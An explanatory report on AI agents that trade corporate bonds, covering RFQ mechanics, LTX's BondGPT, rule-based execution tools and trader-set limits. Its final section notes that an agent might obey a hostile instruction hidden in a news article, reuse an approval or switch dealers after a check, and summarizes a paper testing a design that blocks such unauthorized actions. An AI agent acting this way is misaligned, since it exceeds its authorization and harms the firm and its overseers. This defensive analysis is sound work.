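# Human Approval and Audit Trails for AI Agents That Trade Bonds

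## How corporate bonds trade and what an AI trading agent does

A corporate bond is a loan to a company that investors can trade. Pension funds, insurers and asset managers buy and sell bonds mostly through banks and securities firms, and for decades they did it by telephone and chat message. Much of that trading has since moved to electronic venues, and since June 2026 at least one of them, a US platform called LTX, has let its users build AI agents that trade there. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending an order, as well as to answer questions. According to LTX (2026), four controls keep the human trader in charge: approval by a person, limits on the size and scope of trades, an explanation before every action, and a full record. How much those controls protect anyone depends on how a bond trade works, because only some of its steps can be undone.

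### Buying a corporate bond

Shares trade on exchanges, where an order book lists bids and offers and everyone can see the best price, but most corporate bonds have no central order book. A large company usually has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own maturity and interest rate. Many buyers hold these bonds for years, and many issues go days without a trade. Trading has picked up somewhat. iTiger's *U.S. Corporate Bond Market Undergoes Major Shift* reported that Barclays had found once-dormant issues trading again, especially smaller ones. Still, when the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) agreed in July 2026 to buy the bond venue MarketAxess, its *Intercontinental Exchange to Acquire MarketAxess, Creating a Premier Fixed Income Marketplace* (2026) described bond trading as "disproportionately manual, bilateral, and information-asymmetric"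 compared with equities. ICE has a commercial interest in emphasizing these problems, but few bond traders would disagree with the description.

An investor normally buys from a dealer, a firm that trades for its own account and holds some bonds in inventory. Dealers tell clients what they would like to buy or sell, and traders call this indication of interest an axe. AXA IM's *Greater efficiencies drive bond trading revolution* describes a trading desk that gathers axes, last traded levels and other price sources on one screen. An axe is usually an invitation to negotiate. To get a price it can trade on, the investor sends a request for quote (RFQ), which asks chosen dealers to price a specific bond and size. The dealers typically answer within minutes, and the investor accepts one quote or none.

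Traders usually quote better-rated bonds by their spread, which is the bond's extra yield over a comparable government bond, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the government bond yields 4.2% and the company's bond yields 5.3%, the spread is 110 basis points. A wider spread means a lower price, so buyers prefer a wider one.

In an invented example, a trader wants to buy up to $5 million of a ten-year telecom bond at a spread of at least 100 basis points. The bond is rated BBB+, two notches above the lowest investment grade. Its spread duration is 7.5, so a one-basis-point change in spread moves its price by about 0.075%, or $3,750 on the full order. If one dealer offers the bond at a spread of 104 basis points and another at 102, the first offer is cheaper by roughly $7,500.

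The two quotes show which dealer is cheaper, but to tell whether both are expensive, the desk needs a reference price, an estimate of the bond's current value. Models estimate this value from dealers' axes, past trades in the bond and trades in similar bonds. In the United States, dealers must report their corporate bond trades to TRACE, a system that the brokerage regulator FINRA runs. The reports reach the public only after the trade, and the public feed has long hidden the exact size of investment-grade trades above $5 million. If the telecom bond last traded on Tuesday, Friday's reference price is inferred mostly from other bonds.

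Government bonds are easier to price than corporate bonds. The US Treasury has a few hundred issues outstanding, most of them far larger than any company's, and the newest ones trade all day, partly on order books where dealers trade with one another, so reference prices are seldom stale. More of the trading is also electronic. In Barclays' *Survey says electronic trading in fixed income is hitting new heights*, 70% of clients in "rates" (government bonds and related derivatives) reported doing a high majority of their volume electronically. Barclays estimated that electronic trading would level off at around 80% of market volume, because large or complicated trades are harder to do electronically.

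The US corporate market is worth about $12 trillion, by the figure in Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026). About $62 billion of it changes hands on an average day, which is half of one percent. That daily figure appears in 张, in *AI悄然入场*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, along with Barclays' estimates of how much trading is electronic:

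| US corporate bonds | Electronic share now | Barclays' expectation for the next few years |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 45% | 65% |
| High yield (lower-rated) | about 25% | 50% |

These shares are less certain than they look. The same Barclays analyst, Zornitsa Todorova, has also put electronic trading at more than 50% of US and European investment-grade volume, according to The DESK's *Technology upends traditional credit trading liquidity patterns, Barclays says*. The difference may come from including European bonds or from a different way of counting. Neither number measures automation, let alone AI, because "electronic" covers a person who clicks on a quote as well as a program that trades alone.

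The size of a trade also affects how investors execute it. By the end of 2025, around 35% of investment-grade trades of $5 million or more went through RFQs or portfolio trades (whole lists of bonds priced as one package), up from 7% a little less than a decade earlier, according to the Barclays analysis carried by Bloomberg Law. Most investors still arrange trades of that size in other ways, chiefly by conversation. The hypothetical order is for $5 million, so an agent that sends an RFQ for the full amount is doing what many experienced traders would avoid.

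### Following an agent through a trade

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot act on a market by itself. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program that gives it a list of tools, such as searching the dealers' axes, filling in a ticket or sending an RFQ. Given the trader's instruction and the latest data, the model writes a request to use one of those tools, with the details filled in. The program runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. Every action goes through the program before it reaches the market, so the program can block it.

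Here is how the telecom order could go, with the agent doing every step.

| Step | What the agent does | Who outside the firm learns of it | Can the trader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Compares axes and reported trades with the trader's conditions | Nobody except the venue whose systems run the agent | Nothing to take back |
| Alert | Tells the trader that a dealer is showing the bond at 104 | Nobody else | Nothing to take back |
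| Ticket | Fills in bond, direction, size and lowest acceptable spread | Nobody else | Yes |
| Choice of dealers | Picks, say, four dealers to ask | Nobody else until the RFQ goes out | Yes |
| RFQ | Asks the four for an offer on $5 million | All four dealers | The request, yes; what the dealers have learned, no |
| Acceptance | Takes the best quote | The winning dealer at once, the public once the trade report appears | No |

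Before the RFQ goes out, a mistake wastes little more than the trader's time. Once it is sent, four dealers know that somebody wants $5 million of a bond that seldom trades, and three of them will not get the business. Any of them may raise its offer or buy the bond elsewhere first, and they still have the information if the trader cancels the request. An agent that sends an RFQ every time its condition comes true, and then declines to trade, repeatedly reveals its owner's intentions and teaches dealers not to answer.

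Accepting a quote creates a contract. A dealer may agree to cancel an obvious error but has no general duty to do so. Otherwise, the only way to exit the position is to sell the bond at whatever price dealers will then pay. If the agent bought at a spread of 104 basis points and the best bid is at 109, selling costs five basis points, or $18,750, assuming the market hasn't moved.

### BondGPT, from answers to orders

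LTX is one of the smaller platforms in this market. It is backed by Broadridge, a large supplier of back-office technology to the financial industry, and has more than 40 liquidity providers and 100 investing institutions on the platform. Five large dealers, including Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan, had fully connected to it shortly before the agents appeared.

When BondGPT began in 2023, a trader could type a question about the bond market in plain English and get an answer in seconds, but had to go elsewhere to trade, according to A-Team Insight's *LTX Brings Agentic Capabilities to BondGPT, Moving From Answers to Execution*. Broadridge patented the underlying technology in 2025, and an extension called BondGPT Intelligence was meant to anticipate users' questions, according to The DESK's *BondGPT gains agentic capabilities*. On 16 June 2026 LTX announced agents that users create by writing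 simple instructions. The agents cover every row of the table above: they can send alerts, create tickets, select dealers, launch RFQs and accept prices "to automatically execute", in LTX's words.

The telecom order is a simplified version of an example that LTX's staff gave in an interview, LTX's *Trader TV*. In their example, a trader looks for ten-year BBB+ telecom bonds with a spread wider than 100 basis points that dealers are offering at least 10 basis points wider than the previous day's close. The agent watches axes and trades, ranks what it finds, gives its reasons, and fills in the ticket or executes it. 张 describes users similarly asking for an alert when the spread on a bond rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, widens by more than 50 basis points from the day before, or for a ready-made ticket whenever somebody offers $5 million or more of a ten-year industrial bond rated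 BBB or better at 85 basis points or wider.

On the telecom order, a condition like "10 wider than yesterday" is worth about $37,500 to the buyer if the bond has become cheap for no good reason. But the same condition is also met when the spread widens because the company has lost a lawsuit or is about to lose its rating. A language model might distinguish these cases better than a fixed rule because it can read the news, but it might also give a wrong answer with great confidence.

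LTX's launch release does not specify how much BondGPT relies on the model at that moment. The model may translate the trader's instruction once into an ordinary filter that then runs unchanged, in which case the trader only has to check the translation once. Or it may judge the situation afresh each time, so each run could introduce a new error.

The LTX launch release briefly describes the four controls: a person approves the agent's proposals, policies limit the size and scope of its trades, the agent explains each action before taking it (LTX calls this "built-in explainability"), and everything it does is recorded for auditors. Jim Kwiatkowski, the chief executive, told A-Team Insight that the trader sets the conditions, sizes, prices and counterparties for each agent in advance, so that it stays inside "a clearly defined envelope". These are the vendor's descriptions of its own product,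 and LTX has published no test results with them.

The description is also unclear about approval. In the *Trader TV* interview, one LTX employee says that the trader keeps "final trade approval", and a minute later her colleague says that the agent can "auto-execute" within the trader's parameters. A-Team Insight adds that Broadridge does not build end-to-end autonomous processes. LTX can reconcile these statements by treating the parameters as a kind of approval given beforehand. But approval ordinarily means that a person decides to release one specific action before it happens, and an automatically executed trade is completed without that decision. Any order that executes automatically therefore lacks the first of the four controls at the moment of trading, and the explanation may appear before the action with nobody there to read it.

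Automatic execution may be rare for now. Kwiatkowski said that clients use the agents "primarily in monitoring and alerting workflows". Automatic execution is live, but LTX expects clients to start with human approval and delegate more later. Neither the launch release nor the interview gives the number of agents, RFQs or automatic trades, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone has used automatic execution.

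Kwiatkowski says LTX's pool of axes and investors' anonymous indications typically holds around $100 billion in "average daily volume" across some 10,000 bonds. Since the entire US corporate market trades about $62 billion a day, this figure must measure displayed interest rather than completed trades. An agent that finds a bond there still has to ask for a quote and get one.

Elsewhere in the market, 张 reported that most traders do not trust AI to execute trades on its own and that some firms' compliance rules forbid agents outright. People disagree about how long this caution will last. In October 2026, HSBC's investment banking head said that banks might let AI agents trade bonds within two years, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (البيان, *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي يتداولون في السندات قريباً*, 2026). Traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*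 (2026), published a month later, pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders have an interest in protecting their jobs, but they are also the people who would have to switch the agents on.

### Advice and execution at the other venues

In September, Graham (2026) observed in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* that "agentic" features have become commonplace in capital markets software. The most important difference here between the products called agentic is whether they can send an order.

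Tradeweb, one of the largest electronic bond venues, launched an assistant called TARA the day before LTX's announcement. Clients can ask it about their trading activity, market flows, execution performance and prices. It draws on TRACE reports and Ai-Price, Tradeweb's own source of reference prices. Tradeweb (2026) lists scheduled prompts and automated reports among the planned additions, but not order placement. These additions would bring TARA closer to an agent that watches the market.

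MarketAxess began piloting AIQ Insight at the same time. The tool responds to plain-language requests by searching bond data, comparing relative value and building portfolios, using MarketAxess's reference prices and its scores for how easily a bond will trade. Markets Media's *AIQ Markets, MarketAxess Partner on AI Fixed Income Platform* (2026) mentions auditable answers and governance controls in language close to LTX's, but AIQ Insight is a product that advises, and an audit trail of answers is much easier to build than one of trades.

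Bloomberg's ASKB, which entered beta testing in February 2026, consists of agents, several working in parallel, that search documents, news and research, and write text. A user can save a multi-step task, such as preparing for a company's results, and run it again for another company. When an answer includes data analysis, ASKB also supplies the query code so the user can rerun the analysis. The launch announcement, in Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026), covers only research, mainly company and equity analysis. A later update connects ASKB with a firm's institutional knowledge, according to AI Magazine's *How Bloomberg is Using Agentic AI for Complex Workflows*.

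Intercontinental Exchange instead lets licensed clients access its bond data through the AI platforms they already use, using a common connection standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to Markets Media's *ICE’s Fixed Income Data Available Over AI Platforms* (2026), clients receive data and methodology. A firm could feed these to its own agent, but it would need its own connection to a trading venue and its own controls before the agent could trade.

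In Deutsche Börse's *Trumid Reports Record September and Q3 2025 Market Share*, Trumid, a venue for corporate bonds, reported record trading of $8.5 billion a day in September 2025 and mentioned investing in "technology, automation, and scalability". That phrase does not specify whether a person, a rule or a model sends the order. LeapRate's *Tradeweb to Buy Trumid for $1.97bn* (2026) reported that Tradeweb has since agreed to buy Trumid for about $1.97 billion and expects to close in the first half of 2027. Intercontinental Exchange aims to close its deal for MarketAxess in the same period. If both deals go through, two owners will decide what agents may do on three of the main US venues.

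Of the AI products here, BondGPT is the only one whose maker advertised at launch an agent that can complete a bond trade. Other tools automate execution without a language model, using fixed rules to decide whether an order trades. Markets Media's *Automated ETF Execution Grows at Tradeweb* explains that Tradeweb's AiEX tool lets clients set execution parameters in advance, then routes and times their orders automatically. Markets Media's *MarketAxess Reports Record Revenue* reports that MarketAxess planned improvements to its own automation suite for 2026 and beyond.

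## Automated bond execution by fixed rules

Bond desks delegated trades to software well before language models existed. Tradeweb built AiEX (Automated Intelligent Execution) because a large investor could not handle all its orders at busy times, as Tradeweb's Charlie Campbell-Johnston explained in The TRADE's *Automating trade execution, intelligently*. Orders went straight from the software where the investor kept them, its order management system, to the trading venue, and traded there if they met conditions written in advance. Rule-based tools like this provide the longest record of what happens when a trader stops approving each bond trade.

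### From order to trade

The trader first decides which orders the software may handle. On Tradeweb, adding a tag to the electronic order message is enough to send the order to AiEX, according to Markets Media's *Tradeweb's Automated Execution Volumes Surge*. The client's rules can then set a maximum size, how many dealers to ask, how many must answer and the time allowed.

Tradeweb's *No User Interface. No Problem* (2019) lists further settings for corporate bonds: a score for how easily the bond trades, a tolerance around the reference price, and the number of quotes at which the rule no longer uses the reference price. The reference price comes from Ai-Price, which combines reported corporate bond trades with Tradeweb's own data, as Tradeweb's head of US credit told Markets Media.

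Here is how a rule with invented settings would treat a small order for the telecom bond, $500,000 instead of $5 million.

| Condition | Setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | $1 million | Passes (the full $5 million order would go to the trader) |
| Liquidity score | At least 5 out of 10 | The bond scores 6 and passes |
| Dealers asked | 5 | The RFQ goes out |
| Time allowed | 5 minutes | Four dealers answer |
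| Minimum quotes | 3 | Passes |
| Price tolerance | At most 3 basis points worse than the reference | Best offer 104, reference 106: passes |
| Quotes needed to disregard the reference | 5 | Not reached, so the tolerance applies |

The software buys at 104. At this size a basis point is worth $375, so the trader has paid $750 more than the reference price implied. If the best offer had been 101, the software would have rejected it unless the fifth dealer had also answered, because with five quotes it takes the best one regardless of the reference. The last setting therefore determines whether the desk relies on a pricing model or on competition among dealers when the two disagree.

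MarketAxess's Auto-X works similarly. According to MarketAxess' *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), clients set eligibility criteria and trading parameters, and the company's reference price, CP+, draws on activity on its platforms, its post-trade services and TRACE. According to The DESK's *Bloomberg expands Rule Builder to boost automated fixed income trading*, Bloomberg's Rule Builder lets traders write rules that act on selected orders, and a desk can share, change or disable those rules.

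MarketAxess's Auto-X and Tradeweb's AiEX handle failed orders differently. Basar (2023) reported in *MarketAxess to Increase Automation with Adaptive Auto-X* that when spreads widen, Auto-X adjusts and sends questionable trades back to the trader. AiEX used to send failed orders back to the order management system. For European corporate bonds, traders can now see what is blocking a trade and step in while it is still live, according to WatersTechnology's *Tradeweb adds ‘in-flight’ controls for European credit to AiEX*.

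Bloomberg users can instead have the software resubmit an order immediately if too few dealers answered or none met the limit price. The Full FX's *Bloomberg Enhances Rule Builder* presents this as a way to raise the chance of execution. It probably does, but resubmitting an RFQ also reveals to dealers a second time that somebody wants the bond. The same update lets a desk time orders around economic releases, for instance by holding them until ten minutes after an announcement.

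Some newer tools leave more decisions to the software. With MarketAxess's Adaptive Auto-X, the client chooses a time horizon and a degree of urgency, according to The DESK's *Adaptive Auto-X creates choice in trade automation*. The algorithm then sets how quickly to trade and how much of the order to execute aggressively, MarketAxess's head of automation, Gareth Coltman, told Markets Media. Such an algorithm has discretion over timing, but the trader has already chosen the bond, direction and size.

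### Many trades, much less money

Automated trades made up 28% of credit trades on MarketAxess in 2025 but only 11% of credit volume, according to MarketAxess' *Proxy Statement and Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders*. Both shares were records. "Credit" here includes emerging-market and European bonds as well as US corporate bonds. About one in eight of the company's active clients, 261 firms, used the automated trading tools.

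The gap between 28% and 11% arises because traders mostly automate small orders. About 98% of trades in US investment-grade bonds are below $5 million, but they account for only 55% of volume, according to MarketAxess' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The number of these trades has almost tripled since 2021, partly because of exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and accounts that managers run separately for individual clients. A $100,000 trade can take a trader nearly as long as a $5 million one, so automating small trades saves the most time while putting the least money at risk.

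Basar's figures of $62 billion in automated volume over 383,495 trades give an average trade of about $162,000. At the telecom bond's duration, mispricing a trade of that size by five basis points in yield costs about $600. The same error on the $5 million order costs about thirty times as much. Large orders also depend more on a dealer's willingness to take the other side. Pauli Mortenson, who co-heads fixed income at Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued in Euromoney's *The future of fixed income trading* that investors should automate only what they can without hurting their relationships with dealers.

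One very large investment manager has gone much further by targeting block-size trades. The table compares that manager with MarketAxess clients as a whole and adds the dealers' side from the investment bank Jefferies.

| Automated trading | Period | Share of trades | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MarketAxess credit clients | 2022 results | 20% | 8% |
| All MarketAxess credit clients | 2025 | 28% | 11% |
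| One large manager | About 2023 | 54% | 14% |
| The same manager | Late 2025 | 82% | 35% |
| Dealer algorithms, European investment grade (Jefferies) | First quarter, probably 2025 | 60% | 37% |

These shares imply that in both 2022 and 2025, the average automated trade on MarketAxess was about 40% of the size of the average trade. Across all clients, automation has mainly spread to more trades of the same relative size, although MarketAxess said it was pleased to see clients automating larger trades, and the large manager clearly is. The trades that manager still did by hand were on average more than eight times as large as its automated ones.

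A person still had some part in most of MarketAxess's automated trades in 2022. Basar reported that MarketAxess counted 36% of them as "no-touch", up from 27% a year earlier. Automated trades made up 20% of all trades, so about 7% of all trades went through with no one involved on the investor's side.

These shares also cover only one venue, MarketAxess, which estimated that it handled 17% of US corporate bond volume in 2025. If automation's 11% share also holds for US corporate bonds, automated orders on MarketAxess made up about 2% of that volume.

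Tradeweb's numbers are larger but harder to apply to corporate bonds. Clients made an average of 32,902 AiEX trades a day in 2025, up from 6,234 in 2020, according to Tradeweb's *2025 Annual Report*, but that figure includes government bonds and ETFs. In the third quarter of 2025, daily AiEX trades grew by over 90% from a year earlier for ETFs but only 5% for credit, according to its *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

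Dealers have automated their side more thoroughly. Angela Lobo of Jefferies told a conference that algorithms had priced almost 5,000 bonds in the first quarter and that 96% of RFQs had received at least one algorithmic response. Euromoney gives no year for the conference, and the figures appear to describe Jefferies' own business in Europe. MarketAxess reports that dealer algorithms supplied 88% of responses on its platform in the United States by late 2025. According to its *MKTX Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), they won 30% of its investment-grade block trades in March 2026. A small trade can therefore go through without a person making a decision on either side.

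This also weakens a safeguard in the investor's rule. If five dealers' algorithms price the telecom bond from similar data, their quotes may agree because they share an error, and a rule that ignores the reference price once five quotes arrive would miss the error. Lobo also warned that algorithms are beginning to learn what data gets a dealer included in an RFQ, so a desk that lets software choose its dealers may end up sending requests to the dealers that are best at getting selected.

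### Automation in volatile markets

The venues' figures suggest that traders did not switch their automation off for long when markets fell. But these figures cover whole quarters or years, so a desk could pause its rules for three days without changing them much.

According to Basar, Coltman said automation grew in every quarter of the volatile year before February 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, when geopolitical shocks briefly widened spreads, automated volume on MarketAxess reached a record $144 billion. The company's chief executive said on its earnings call that clients continued to use automation "even in more volatile periods". MarketAxess earns money from these tools, and daily figures would be much better evidence of whether clients keep using them in volatile markets. The company is unlikely to disclose more soon, because it suspended its earnings calls and monthly volume releases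 when it agreed to be bought by ICE (MarketAxess, 2026).

April 2025, when US tariff announcements shook markets, is harder to assess. MarketAxess handled a record $1 trillion of credit trades in that quarter, according to Markets Media's *MarketAxess Beats $1tr in Quarterly Credit Trading* (2025). Electronic trading evidently kept working, but the total includes trades made by people clicking on quotes. Automated volume rose 15% over 2025 as a whole, so a long retreat from automation is unlikely, but an annual figure is little help in judging the worst days.

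Reference prices were more obviously unreliable in March 2020. Creamer (2026), in *The 2026 Fixed Income Trading Technology Report*, quotes Dwayne Middleton, head of global fixed income trading at the asset manager T. Rowe Price, who recalled that only ETFs showed where bonds might trade. ETF shares trade all day on an exchange, so their prices moved while traditional pricing models fell behind. Middleton did not quantify the lag. Pricing models now update faster, but they still rely on past trades and quotes, which lag the market when prices fall suddenly.

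A stale reference price affects buyers and sellers differently. Suppose the telecom bond's reference spread is still 105 basis points after the market has moved to 150, and a dealer offers the bond at 140. The buyer's rule accepts the offer because it is 35 basis points better than the reference, but the buyer has overpaid by ten basis points, or $37,500 on the full order. A seller's rule would refuse a bid at 155, which is close to the market, because it is 50 basis points worse than the reference. A tolerance that also rejected quotes that looked too good would have stopped the purchase.

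Automation can also stop without anyone deciding to suspend it. When dealers stop answering, orders fail the minimum-quote condition and return to the desk. The large manager's traders normally handle 18 of every 100 tickets. If half of the automated tickets came back, they would have 59, more than three times as many, at a time when each one needs the most thought. A desk that had cut its staff to match normal workloads would then have too few traders.

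### What an agent adds

Rules-based execution already uses statistical models. MarketAxess uses machine learning in its reference prices and in a tool that predicts which dealers are likely to offer a good price. But the rule still compares numbers with limits that somebody set. A language model can also take an instruction in plain English and use information that nobody has turned into numbers, such as a news report. How a desk should oversee the model depends on whether it translates the instruction into a rule once or makes a new judgment each time.

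A trader might type, "Buy up to $5 million of ten-year BBB+ telecom bonds at 100 or wider if they are 10 wider than yesterday." The model translates this into a filter with conditions for sector, rating, maturity, spread, daily change and size. A simple translation error can be expensive. If the model reads $5 million as a limit per bond and three bonds qualify, the software buys $15 million. The trader can catch this mistake by reading the finished filter or running it on last month's data.

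A model that judges each opportunity may decline to buy a bond when a lost lawsuit explains the wider spread, and avoiding that purchase could easily be worth more than the time saved on typing. But the same model may buy the next day on identical figures because the news report was missing or worded differently. A reviewer cannot discover this by reading the instruction beforehand, and a month of good decisions is only a sample of what the model might do.

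| | The model writes the rule | The model decides each time |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can check beforehand | The finished conditions | The instruction, and the model's decisions on test cases |
| Same inputs twice | Same decision | Possibly a different decision |
| Likely mistake | One misreading, repeated on every matching order | Scattered errors that depend on the case |
| When to check again | When the rule or its data sources change | While it runs, and after every change of model |

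A desk that uses a model to write rules can therefore supervise those rules much as it supervises AiEX. If the model decides at run time, the desk has to keep examining individual decisions and needs to know which model version made them. A desk can also combine the two approaches by having a model propose trades and using fixed rules to approve or block them.

In their public descriptions, AiEX, Auto-X and Rule Builder all follow conditions that clients set in advance, and no language model decides whether to trade. It is unclear from LTX's launch release whether BondGPT also works this way. Two weeks before the launch, Creamer wrote about an example of AI that anticipates that a trader will want to sell an illiquid bond and prepares an RFQ ticket when a buyer appears. In LTX's demonstration, the agent ranks bonds and gives reasons. Both examples suggest some judgment at run time, at least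 in proposing trades, although a fixed formula could rank the bonds and a template could supply the reasons.

None of this establishes what triggers an automatic trade on BondGPT. A client could ask LTX to show the conditions the model wrote and to confirm that nothing else can trigger an order. Without that confirmation, it would be safer to assume the model decides on each trade.

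## Trader-set parameters and limits on the agent

An order sent to the market must specify exactly one bond, one size, a worst acceptable spread and a list of dealers, whether the model writes a rule once or decides each time. A trader's short instruction leaves many of these values unspecified, so the protection the parameters give depends on who fills them in and which software checks the result.

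### From a sentence to an order

A shorter version of the telecom instruction is "Buy up to $5 million of ten-year BBB+ telecom bonds at 100 or wider." The model turns this into typed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value, such as a number, a time or a bond identifier. In the invented example below, the instruction supplies fewer than half of the values the order needs.

| Field | Value | Does the sentence supply it? |
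|---|---|---|
| Bond filter | US telecom company, BBB+, 9 to 11 years left | Partly |
| Side | Buy | Yes |
| Size | $5 million in total, across all matching bonds | Partly |
| Spread floor | 100 basis points | Yes |
| Price tolerance | At most 3 basis points tighter than the reference price | No |
| Maximum age of data | 4 hours | No |
| Dealers | Five named dealers, of whom three must answer | No |
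| Expiry | 4 p.m. today | No |
| Daily cap | $5 million and two RFQs | No |

Even familiar terms need interpreting. A ten-year bond issued four years ago has six years left, and its price moves much less for each basis point of yield than a new ten-year bond's. One rating agency may rate the company BBB+ and another BBB. The model can infer the trader's meaning, or the software can either apply a default or refuse to start until the trader has filled in every field. Refusing takes the most time, but it ensures that the trader sees all nine values before any of them takes effect.

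After the trader confirms the fields, the agent watches the market and proposes a specific order. A program with no language model should then check the proposal against the fields in two stages. It must check the bond, side, size, dealers, expiry, daily cap and age of the data before the RFQ goes out, because the request reveals the planned trade to the dealers and this can't be undone. It can check the spread, tolerance and number of quotes only after the dealers respond. The program releases the acceptance only if every check passes.

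The daily cap also has to count orders in progress. Otherwise, an agent could send two RFQs for $5 million a minute apart, pass the check both times because neither had traded yet, and end up with $10 million of bonds.

### The trader's, the firm's and the venue's limits

The trader can change all nine fields at any time, so they offer little protection against the trader's own mistakes. If the trader types $50 million instead of $5 million, an order for $50 million is within the parameters. Someone else, usually the firm's risk or compliance staff, has to set the limit that stops it. Their policy might restrict each agent to $10 million a day, approved dealers, and investment-grade bonds. Regulators also require some firms to run such checks.

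A policy limit can be hard, meaning that code blocks the order and the trader cannot override it, or soft, meaning that the software warns the trader but lets them continue. People click past soft limits, as a trader at Citigroup did in 2022. With an agent, the desk also has to decide who receives the warning, because a soft limit offers almost no protection if the agent can dismiss it.

The venue also sets limits, but these may cover different things from the trader's. Under Tradeweb's *MTF Rulebook* (2026), which covers its UK venue, automatic execution proceeds "if responses meet the Parameters previously specified by the Participant". The venue therefore enforces the client's conditions without judging whether they are sensible. The rulebook also requires each client to have its own controls against erroneous instructions, which include RFQs as well as orders.

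Brokers can impose cruder limits that are harder to get wrong. Robinhood restricted its retail customers' agents to long orders in shares, with more assets to follow, according to its guide *Trading with your agent*. An agent could not sell short even if it misread its instructions. Within that limit, it could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it not to ask.

LTX's public statements leave it unclear which limits the trader sets and which the firm sets. The "policy-driven limits" in its launch release sound like the firm's, but Kwiatkowski told A-Team Insight that the trader predefines the "parameters, conditions and scope". Neither statement covers whether a trader can override a policy limit. A client should find that out before switching on automatic execution.

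### A trade within its limits that loses $37,500

A-Team Insight asked Kwiatkowski what happens when an agent acts on a stale or mispriced condition and makes a trade the trader would have refused. He answered that the guardrails should prevent such trades, so that the trader never has to recover from something unexpected. That works only if the parameters rule out the trades the trader would refuse, and a spread floor alone often doesn't.

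Suppose the trader sets the floor at a spread of 100 basis points on Monday, when the telecom bond's fair spread is 98, and leaves the other protective fields blank. By Thursday, investors have sold telecom bonds and the fair spread is 112. A dealer with an outdated price offers $5 million at 102, and the agent buys. The trade satisfies the floor, but the buyer has given up ten basis points of spread. Each basis point is worth $3,750 on this trade, so the buyer has overpaid by about $37,500.

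Any of four additional parameters could have stopped the purchase, though each would also stop some good trades.

| Extra parameter | Effect on this trade | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 basis points tighter than the reference price | Stops it if the reference has moved to 112, but not if it still shows 103 | Fair offers, whenever the reference is too wide |
| Data no more than 4 hours old | Stops it if no newer information has arrived | Most opportunities in a bond that goes days without a trade |
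| At least three quotes | Stops it, because only one dealer answered | Trades in bonds that few dealers cover |
| Expiry at the end of each day | Stops it, because Monday's floor has lapsed | A few minutes each morning to renew the order |

Expiry probably offers the best trade-off here. It makes the trader review the floor before renewing the order, and the agent misses only the opportunities that appear between expiry and renewal. Expiry does not protect against market moves within the day.

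The age limit on the reference price has to apply to the newest trade or quote that went into it. A pricing model may recalculate the price every minute even though nobody has traded the bond for days, so the price's timestamp shows only when the model last ran. For a bond that seldom trades, the desk will have to accept recent trades in similar bonds, or the agent will hardly ever act.

Requiring three quotes can improve the price as well as block a bad one. If two more dealers had answered at 109 and 111, the agent would have bought at 111 and saved $33,750 compared with the offer at 102. But all three quotes may share an error, and an RFQ that fails because too few dealers answer still reveals the order.

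The price tolerance involves the clearest trade-off, and a desk can calculate it roughly. This example uses invented numbers, but a desk could estimate its own from past trades. It assumes that the reference price is right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 4 basis points. It also assumes that a fair offer is 1 basis point tighter than the bond's true spread and a bad offer is 10 basis points tighter.

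| Tolerance | Fair offers rejected | Bad offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 basis points | 31% | 4% |
| 6 basis points | 11% | 16% |
| 10 basis points | 1% | 50% |

If one offer in twenty is bad, tightening the tolerance from 10 to 6 saves about $64,000 per hundred offers and rejects about nine more fair ones. This is worth doing if losing a fair offer costs the desk less than about $7,200. Tightening it from 6 to 3 saves only about $22,000 more and rejects another 19 fair offers, so it is worth doing only if each lost offer costs less than about $1,150, or 0.3 basis points. A rejected order usually returns to the trader, who may still be able to buy the bond by hand, so part of the loss is the trader's time. A desk with plenty of traders can therefore use a tighter tolerance than one that bought the agent so it would need fewer traders.

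### Why a rule in a prompt does not bind the order

A developer could put any of these limits into the agent's prompt, the text the model reads before it acts, for example "Never buy more than 3 basis points tighter than the reference price." The model will usually comply. But the prompt only affects what the model writes. If the model misreads the price, gives more weight to another sentence or follows a hostile instruction hidden in a news article, it can still write a request to buy at 102. The program that runs the tools will send the order unless separate code stops it.

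Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose a design in which the model can never send an order by itself. It can only submit a typed proposal, which they call a financial action intent. Besides the asset, amount and venue, the proposal names the agent, the person accountable for it and the version of the policy that applies. Independent code checks all this and, if everything passes, issues a signed token for that exact proposal. The program that connects to the market then applies a second test:

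Execute(*I*, *t*) = 1 if and only if Verify(*τ*) = 1, Bind(*τ*, *h*(*I*)) = 1, *t* < *t*ₑₓₚ and Unused(*n*) = 1

Here *I* is the proposed order, *t* is the time and *τ* is the token. The token must be genuine, match *h*(*I*), and be unexpired, and its serial number *n* must be unused. *h*(*I*) is a digital fingerprint of the order that changes if anyone alters a field. If the agent gets permission to buy $5 million from one dealer and then changes the dealer, the fingerprint no longer matches. The agent also can't use the same permission twice, because the serial number will already have been used.

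Gong and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones on 36 synthetic unauthorized actions in corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. A "direct agent" with no independent check let all 36 through. A "prompt policy" baseline, which ran common checks in the same software layer as the agent, let 20 through. The separated design let none through. All three designs accepted the eight valid actions in the test.

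The baseline caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. Its 20 failures involved out-of-date policies, injected instructions, reused permissions, and changes to the recipient or payment route after the check. On the telecom order, the agent could similarly use last week's dealer list, obey an instruction inserted in a news article, buy twice on one approval or switch dealers after the check. A single check of the order's contents can be correct and still miss all of these.

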